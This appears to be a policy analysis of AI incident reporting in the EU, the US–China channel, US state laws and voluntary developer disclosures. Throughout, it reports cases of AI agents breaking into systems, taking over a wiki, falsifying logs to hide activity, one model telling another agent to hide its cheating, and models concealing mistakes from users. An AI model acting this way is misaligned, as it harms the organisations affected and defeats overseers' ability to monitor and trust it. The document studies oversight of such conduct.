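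The AI Office has staffing problems too. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. The experts who led the Code's drafting had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. In July 2026 the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all of them joined the safety staff, the total would be 78. The experts thought the quality of staff was as important as the number, and urged the Commission to copy AISI, which had recruited from leading developers by paying more and hiring faster.

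A single office with 78 specialists can still do more than 27 national offices with a few each, particularly when it can threaten to restrict a model across the whole EU market. Before releasing a model, the Code's signatories must send the AI Office a report on its characteristics, its risks and what they have done about them. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, considered this the most notable of the Code's further commitments. Few national authorities could make much use of such a report on their own.

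The providers' side has had few complaints about how the Office has dealt with companies. Mätzler describes its approach before August as "very cooperative" and sees the formal requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have prepared. According to IAPP, Anthropic's representative stressed voluntary work, telling MEPs that the company was focused on helping the cybersecurity field prepare collectively for more capable models. The representative pointed to a programme that helps about 150 organisations find weaknesses in their systems. The programme is useful to the organisations Anthropic selects, but it does not give anyone the right to examine Anthropic.

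Access to models has improved since the Commission's fruitless meetings about Mythos. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its release, but to Mythos only five months after Anthropic first announced it. The Act's approaching powers and parliamentary pressure probably both contributed. The Commission had warned that it would insist on access from August if necessary, but Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, a month after 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to have access.

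The European Parliament had less success getting answers itself. Its internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing on Mythos in May, but the company declined, citing short notice. MEPs instead questioned officials from the Commission, the AI Office and ENISA. Anthropic's representative answered MEPs' questions at a later meeting. Like the British and Australian parliaments, the European Parliament relied partly on officials for information and partly on a company's willingness to attend.

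National parliaments have even less direct access to the AI Office. A member of the Dutch or Irish parliament can press the national AI regulator about a bank's lending software, but the regulator can fairly reply that the AI Office is responsible for OpenAI's models. The member must then go through a minister or an MEP. Pooling has therefore given Europeans as a group a much stronger regulator, though one further removed from national legislators.

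The EU has also left the decision to enforce to the Commission alone. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States. A single member state would probably find that pressure harder to resist than the Commission does. But if the Commission gives in, no national authority can take over the case.

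## The United States: an incident channel with China and the gaps in reporting law at home

The EU can demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it has a statute and a large market. The United States is home to both companies, so it could know more about frontier models than any other government. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. At the time no general federal statute required developers to report incidents, so companies were mostly free to withhold the information the US government had agreed to share.

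### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed the idea in California in 2023, before the present administration, and their officials met in Switzerland the next year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in going further until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

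On 20 September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

The White House published the result in one sentence, announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. Beijing's list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*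 (2026), has almost the same sentence in seventh place but keeps the term AI.

Neither leader had raised expectations of new rules. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious and spoke about keeping AI under human control.

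### What they left undefined

American officials have described the channel's scope in different ways. The summit statements cover "incidents" without qualification. In New York, Bessent spoke of threats to national security. On 10 November he told an audience there that the channel was for "serious incidents", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also said each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

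Specialists disagree about how serious an incident would have to be for the two countries to use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent getting into websites without permission, in either country, would likely be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects both sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

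Neither government has named the office that will send and receive the alerts. Bessent's Treasury led the talks, but Triolo thinks the work needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI institute or a new regulator. The choice affects domestic oversight because a legislative committee could fairly easily ask about a regulator's published log, while a channel between two security agencies would probably stay classified.

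The last gap is who else sees the messages, since the short texts from Washington and Beijing mention no legislature, affected organisation or third country. The omission may be deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought the channel would be valuable if an AI agent entered sensitive infrastructure and the other government had to decide whether it was under attack. A warning would then have to be fast and the other side would have to believe it, and publicity could interfere with that.

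### The November talks

Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to deal with specifics in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It lists as unresolved what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Bessent publicly described a softer agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology.

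Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). None of these accounts describes a threshold for incident alerts.

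The details were left to the separate dialogue between Bessent's and He's teams. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether it went ahead or what it settled. In early December the channel was therefore still an agreement in principle, with no publicly known definition, operator or message.

### A demand with no penalty attached

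Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. The US government has started work on such a system, but so far mostly through announcements.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came five days later and involved an Anthropic test model that had sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

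The Force responded with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The officials wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. They added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." They also told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, which is more than the EU's law requires of a company that reports to the AI Office.

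But the Force did not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately". As Curi and colleagues noted, it also did not make clear how it would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for not reporting. A federal agency generally needs a statute to fine a company for failing to report, and the Force cited none. It relied on national security and on the accord that AI companies signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding".

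Clayton's own account a week later was more tentative. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he uses the visa applications to explain why the Force is *considering* mandatory reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The charter it adopted that day allows 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

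Companies may well comply anyway. Several of them sell to the government, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that they were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. The administration also showed in June that it could restrict foreigners' access to a model at short notice. But this pressure works best on incidents that officials already know about, so a company that has told nobody about a breach has little to fear from it.

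### What the states require

Three states have reporting laws, and all three passed them before the summit.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary that identifies no company. It may also forward individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security.

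Foreign governments are not on that list. A report filed in California would therefore normally reach the Chinese or Australian government only if the Office chose to forward it to federal officials and they chose to share it, and neither is required to do so. The company could also write to the foreign government itself, as OpenAI eventually did in Australia.

SB 53 also covers a narrow set of incidents. Most of its definition requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this makes catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and probably falls outside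 the definition. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. But OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during a safety exercise.

Suppose, to use Chan's hospital example, that an agent run by a Californian developer accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. If patients are injured because the developer lost control of the model, SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to file a report. The Chinese government will have decided whether the shutdown was an attack long before then. If the staff manage with paper records and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report the shutdown at all, and the US government could learn of it from the Chinese government.

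New York's RAISE Act will require faster reporting. From 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reports will go to the state, which is setting up an office for frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services. That office will publish an annual report, so legislators can expect regular accounts of its work, though these may come many months after an incident.

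Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could matter more than a shorter reporting deadline, because reporting laws depend on a company noticing an incident and recognising it as one. An outside auditor might find incidents the company missed or chose to ignore.

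A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in early December. Until Congress passes a reporting law, the federal government has to rely on what companies tell it and what states forward. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force successfully challenged a state's reporting requirement, the administration would lose one of its few reliable sources of information for its channel with China.

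### CAISSI's uncertain position

CAISSI, the US testing centre, seems a natural place for the technical staff Triolo has in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in August 2024 to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary and concern testing. CAISSI would not necessarily have learned through them about the Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation.

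The centre has only about an eighth of AISI's budget. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing, so the administration can change its mission or close it without new legislation. It has had three names since the Biden administration founded it. A foreign institute that agrees to exchange results with CAISSI can't be sure the same partner will exist after the next election, and no statute obliges the centre to report its findings to Congress.

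Voluntary requests can be effective. The White House reportedly got OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers by asking. But the president's staff decide whether to use that influence, and it gives a congressional committee nothing to enforce.

### The Federal Trade Commission acts without a treaty

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models,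 according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

None of this depends on an international agreement. The FTC is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, and it can ask a federal court to compel an answer if a company refuses to give one. An Australian or British committee questioning the same executives had to rely on them to attend voluntarily.

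The FTC's power is poorly suited to AI safety. The Commission has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, for instance by overstating how well its safeguards worked, and an honest company with a dangerous model may have done neither. It also investigates after the event. A settlement could go further, because FTC orders often last for many years and sometimes require companies to report future security incidents. A developer that settled on such terms would have a federal reporting duty even if Congress had not passed one.

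The FTC's governing statute protects confidential material but does not allow the Commission to withhold it from Congress on that ground. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 also lets the FTC share files with foreign law enforcement agencies investigating similar conduct, if they keep the files confidential. Either route could serve overseers better than the channel with China, at least for American models. However, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating the developers while helping the White House negotiate their cooperation.

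### Whether the channel creates pressure for a reporting law

The argument is that the United States has agreed to warn China about serious incidents and will look foolish if it keeps learning of them late, so officials will want a law that makes companies report them. Triolo's point about domestic systems supports this, and so does the timing, since the Force made its demand only two weeks after the summit.

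The Force's stated reasons don't support a link to the channel. Its October statement mentions the misuse of government systems, national security and harm to Americans, but neither China nor the channel. Clayton also gave domestic reasons when he spoke about mandatory reporting. Representative Yassamin Ansari was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer when she called on Congress in November to rein in frontier developers. The companies' own disclosures explain the change of mood in Washington at least as well as diplomacy does, and the state laws did not result from the summit.

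A weaker version of the claim may still prove right. Putnam found that foreign commitments helped officials who already wanted a policy and could not get it past opponents at home. Clayton may be such an official. After meeting Xi, Trump said that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", which anyone in the administration arguing for a reporting duty could cite. But on the same trip Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so a foreign commitment could equally become an argument against the duty. The Force's recommendations in February will be better evidence than anything available now, particularly if they ask for legislation and cite the channel as a reason.

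The California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow, but that California could go first in building trust and a legal framework. States have already moved ahead of the federal government on reporting.

### Whether the channel keeps Congress out

Congress had little visible part in the agreement. Bessent's department negotiated it, the leaders announced it, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI became public through a television interview. This is close to what Moravcsik would predict, with the executive negotiating alone and free to choose what it reports back.

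Congress has some protection against secret commitments. The Case–Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send it the text of international agreements. Since 2023 this has included important non-binding agreements, except those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. If the channel has a founding document, Congress can probably get it, although that could depend on which agency signs. The Act does not cover messages later sent through the channel.

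Secrecy between the executive and the developers also arose independently of China. Tucker reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The administration did not entirely exclude congressional leaders, since House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September meeting that produced the companies' accord. But inviting the Speaker is a poor substitute for a report that a committee, including its minority members, has a right to read.

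For incidents involving American models, the channel need not leave Congress much worse off. Congress can subpoena the companies, which legislators in Canberra or London cannot do, and a committee can ask OpenAI directly for whatever it told the White House. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president of the same party.

If a Chinese developer's agent got into an American water company's systems and Beijing sent a warning, the executive branch might be the only body in the United States that knew the cause. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information, which gives officials a respectable reason to tell Congress little. A congressional committee could question the water company if it knew which one was affected, but it could not subpoena the Chinese developer or the ministry that sent the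 warning.

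## What developers choose to share: voluntary reports, industry exchange and deals with foreign governments

The US government can alert China to an AI incident only if a company has first reported it. Most international monitoring does not depend on companies volunteering information. Under the labour conventions that Ma studied, governments report on their own laws and conduct. In aviation and nuclear power, they report largely on businesses that need a licence to operate and can lose it for hiding a fault. A frontier developer needs no licence to train a model in the United States. It holds the records, decides which recorded events count as incidents and, unless one of the few reporting laws applies, chooses whom to tell.

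Few developers had explained in advance how they would make these choices. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than a certain level of protection, but did not mention foreign governments. Google DeepMind aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a model that posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. Both statements concerned what a model might do, so neither clearly covered an agent that had already broken into someone's computers.

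### Incidents that outsiders revealed first

OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour on 16 September 2026, along with its first six reports. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), employees can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. The teams can publish a case before they have fully explained the behaviour.

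The six reports are fairly frank. In one case, an unreleased model told an agent during training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide the times it had cheated on a task. Other models concealed mistakes from users or left instructions for future versions of themselves. Most reporting laws would probably not cover these cases because the incidents seem to have done little or no harm, but a regulator would want to see such early signs. OpenAI warned that the six were not a complete list and did not show how often its models misbehave.

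The framework came about two weeks after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew about the takeover but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, and it promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

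The best-known cases of 2026 became public in different ways:

| Incident | Developer | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Takeover of a German wiki | OpenAI | Reuters |
| Intrusion into RubyGems | OpenAI | Third parties |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI's email |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |
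| Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in British tests | Anthropic | AISI |
| Visa applications to the State Department | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The table includes only incidents that became known, so it cannot show what share developers disclose. It does suggest when outsiders can learn of incidents without developers reporting them. AISI had its own test records, and the wiki and RubyGems were on the open internet, where other people could notice the problem. The Medicare portal was also online, but nobody noticed the problem there.

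One company's disclosure can also prompt another to investigate. Anthropic searched its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack, although no law required it to.

Even with a reporting law, deciding what counts as an incident would remain a problem. The German wiki was in the EU, where developers already had to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not consider the takeover a security incident. In September the Commission planned to assess incidents case by case, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told MLex was "not enough for legal certainty". A law would still let a regulator reject a company's classification, whereas without one a journalist can only report that the classification is wrong.

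Anthropic has also described its risks to investors in a draft prospectus for a stock market listing, which devotes 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors and warns that advanced models could "resist shutdown", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. American securities law requires companies to describe important risks before they sell shares to the public. Since investors may sue over an omission, companies have good reason to include every danger they can think of, which makes the prospectus a poor guide to which dangers are most likely. Still, people who might buy Anthropic's shares have a firmer right to a warning than most of the governments whose systems its agents might enter.

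### What six companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong. Under their 2025 agreement, members can exchange three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, including ways of getting round its safeguards or corrupting its training data.
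- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it, and members can share who might be responsible and what methods they use.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

An agent's break-in does not have a category of its own, though it could reveal something that belongs in one of these.

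The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either research or an attack. It says the exchange has made members' models safer, which is plausible because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But neither the update nor the Forum's later brief gives the number of exchanges or an example of a fault that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot verify the benefit.

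Regulators receive nothing directly from this exchange. In February the Forum planned to open the arrangement to other developers and, "as needed", to build channels with governments. By May it was still exploring how to share information with them.

The Frontier Model Forum also restricts how members use the information they share. It lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, Google can use the warning to fix its own model and improve its monitoring. But the list does not include telling a regulator or a newspaper if Google concludes that OpenAI is taking too long to fix its model. A law that required Google to disclose this would presumably override the agreement. Where no such law exists, the agreement limits what members can do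 with the information, even though they are best able to judge each other's conduct.

There are sensible reasons for this. A jailbreak is useful to attackers until every affected company has fixed it, and companies would be unlikely to share their weaknesses if a competitor could publish them. The Forum also had to design the exchange so that rivals could talk without breaking competition law.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, defended private channels before a committee of the US House of Representatives in June. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he argued that the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers knew too little about it. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He also asked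 for clear guidance on when information companies voluntarily give agencies could become public.

Companies do need to know that before they write to an agency. But Forum members could already brief each other privately on offensive hacking. If legislators were badly informed while the companies had a working exchange, strengthening it would not obviously help them. It would help only if someone had to pass the information on to them.

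Closer cooperation between leading developers also worries some of their competitors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so companies could work together on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but a regulator that sees only the results of a private exchange can't easily tell a safety measure from an agreement that keeps smaller competitors out.

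### The Hiroshima reports

Unlike the Forum's exchange, the OECD's reporting framework is public. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and which produced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers online (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

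The questions cover how a company identifies and manages risks, how it governs itself, what it tells the public, how it labels AI-generated content and what safety research it supports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) also lists incident reporting and information sharing. A company might therefore explain how it handles incidents, but it does not have to notify the OECD of each one.

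Thirteen companies had committed to taking part by the launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others were Japanese, and Meta had not committed. The first round produced reports from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Few companies build the most capable models, so this is a respectable number of frontier developers, but it is a small share of the businesses the framework is meant to attract.

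Readers have no independent assurance that the answers are true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes the OECD's emphasis that listing a participant is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A review by the Mexican university UDLAP found that about half of the people working in AI knew of the framework, but not in depth. The reviewers wanted the OECD to make reports easier to compare and to ask for more detail about auditing, so that readers could distinguish what companies had done from what they intended to do.

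The OECD released a second version in mid-2026, mainly to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized businesses. It invites organisations to update their reports every year and planned to use those submitted by 1 September in its next analysis (OECD, 2026). A simpler form may well bring in more companies, but it does little to verify what they report. A report updated once a year would also be a slow way to learn that an agent had escaped in June.

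There is no well-known case of a legislator, regulator or campaign group using a Hiroshima report to expose a developer's failings or win a change. The British and Australian committees relied on witnesses, letters and news stories. This is roughly what Ma's findings on self-reporting would predict. A patient researcher could still compare a company's answer on incidents with its later behaviour. For example, if OpenAI had described a procedure for notifying affected organisations, an MP could have asked how a 29-day delay was consistent with it.

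### Agreements with Singapore and Australia

Some governments have made agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and Singapore's digital ministry signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 October 2026. Besides exchanges on testing and incident response, Anthropic offers research, data and policy expertise as Singapore develops its AI rules, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*.

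Singapore gets some practical help from this relationship. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and the country's AI Safety Institute held a session to train officials and civil society experts in evaluating models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. A civil society group that can test a released model itself depends less on what the developer tells it. But Anthropic would have trained people who test its own models, and it would be advising on the rules too.

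Anthropic's head of policy for the region said the company would inform governments of incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". This leaves the timing to the company, as does OpenAI's promise to write once it is "confident".

On the day of the signing, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, asked tech companies for much more. He said Singapore and many other countries wanted "full transparency immediately" when something happened, because only the companies would know exactly what it was, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. Asked whether they had agreed, he described "an attitude of cooperation" and called the talks a work in progress.

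Members of Singapore's own parliament had raised the issue a week earlier. One asked whether AI agents had breached any public agencies, and another asked whether developers had to notify the authorities promptly about cyber incidents. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, replied that agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised agents. She said the government asks developers for information and access to models but does not require them to provide either, partly because a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less. The Straits Times reported her answer in *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*.

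The first half of that answer is weaker than it sounds, because Australia could have said the same on 9 September, the day before OpenAI's email. The second half is the best official argument for leaving reporting voluntary. A small country has reason to take it seriously, because a developer that disliked Singapore's demands could offer its newest services elsewhere first.

The minister was avoiding a requirement for fear of losing cooperation, but OpenAI's response makes that danger look smaller. Two days after Shanmugam spoke, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline. He told The Straits Times that governments should choose their own deadlines, within common standards, because some want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. At least one company was therefore publicly inviting the government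 to impose a requirement. Companies can easily support a rule before it is drafted, but Singapore could test OpenAI's support by drafting one.

Singapore also has a financial interest in AI developers. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round the following February. OpenAI has committed S$300 million to the country, largely for an applied AI laboratory. These ties may give ministers easier access to company leaders. They also give the government something to lose if a damaging incident becomes public, and MPs could reasonably ask how it keeps its financial interests separate from oversight.

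Anthropic's earlier agreement with Australia shows how little such a document can require. The Australian Government (2026) published the text, dated 1 April. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute about capabilities and risks, and cooperation on energy, skills and start-ups. It does not require Anthropic to notify the government of incidents, and it is "not intended to have legal effect". If OpenAI had signed the same text, it would have had no clearer duty to report the Medicare breach. However, because the agreement was published, MPs could read it and see what was missing.

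### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, combines several of these ideas. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations, including the safety groups LawZero and SaferAI.

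Governments, developers and researchers agreed to use the Network's work to build a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised better early warning of serious incidents and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

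The repository could be a real improvement for people outside government. If it names the models, which the Network's published exercises did not, a Dutch MP or a Canadian consumer group could compare them without access to a confidential exchange. Its usefulness depends heavily on who decides what is sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, it could withhold an unflattering result by arguing, sometimes correctly, that attackers might learn from it.

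Two other promises could reduce the companies' control over information. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and governments planned secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals. An employee who knew about the German wiki could have used such a channel in the spring, months before Reuters published the story. Governments can set up these channels without the companies' agreement. The channels would help overseers most if reports could go to a regulator or parliamentary committee as well as a ministry.

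Libnanews (2026) reports that the communiqué contains no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Canada had just announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies whose commitments it would have to follow up.

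BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Britain and Japan are not listed as signatories either, although their leaders took part in the meeting, as did the US treasury secretary. Google and Meta have both said that their models hacked other organisations, so two of the four developers with publicly known cases have made no promise under the Call. The American and Chinese governments, which have the strongest legal hold over developers in their countries, have made none either.

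Even among signatories, an alert system needs agreement about what to report. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, called for standard definitions of incidents and accidents, according to Business Standard (2026). Another speaker, Marko Grobelnik, said existing systems for monitoring incidents provided almost no information about their causes. A regulator using a shared database that omitted causes could learn that agents often escape, but not whether poor monitoring, weak test environments or the models themselves were responsible.

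Singapore's proposed pilot has an advantage here because it would not rely on developers alone. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* that governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI also encounter serious failures and near misses. A hospital or bank could report that an agent had nearly caused damage even if the developer did not think the event worth mentioning. Such reports would add outside evidence of the kind that helped the ILO's complaints committee. The pilot would work less well for breaches the victim has not noticed.

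### Whether voluntary sharing makes up for missing law

The case for voluntary sharing is strongest in countries that have no AI law and little prospect of enforcing one against an American company, because they can benefit from it now. OpenAI answered Singapore within two days of Shanmugam's request, while Australia does not expect to legislate until 2027. Many of the organisations that OpenAI has contacted about its agents must be in countries whose regulators could not have forced it to contact them. Most of these organisations would remain uninformed for years if OpenAI waited for each of their countries to pass a law.

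Wei and Heim's review suggests that voluntary reports can also be franker, and they can cover minor events. A company that expects a fine will report only what meets the legal definition of an incident. OpenAI's account of a model telling an agent to conceal cheating probably goes beyond what any current law would have required. The Forum argues that near misses and ambiguous signs should be reported voluntarily for this reason, and that a very broad reporting duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports.

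But a company can stop sharing, or change whom it shares with, at any time. Britain had years of early access to models before Anthropic withheld one, and Britain had no right to object. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, which is considerate to a small business that has just suffered a break-in. It also lets a government agency keep its own security failure from the public. Services Australia hoped for something similar after the Medicare breach.

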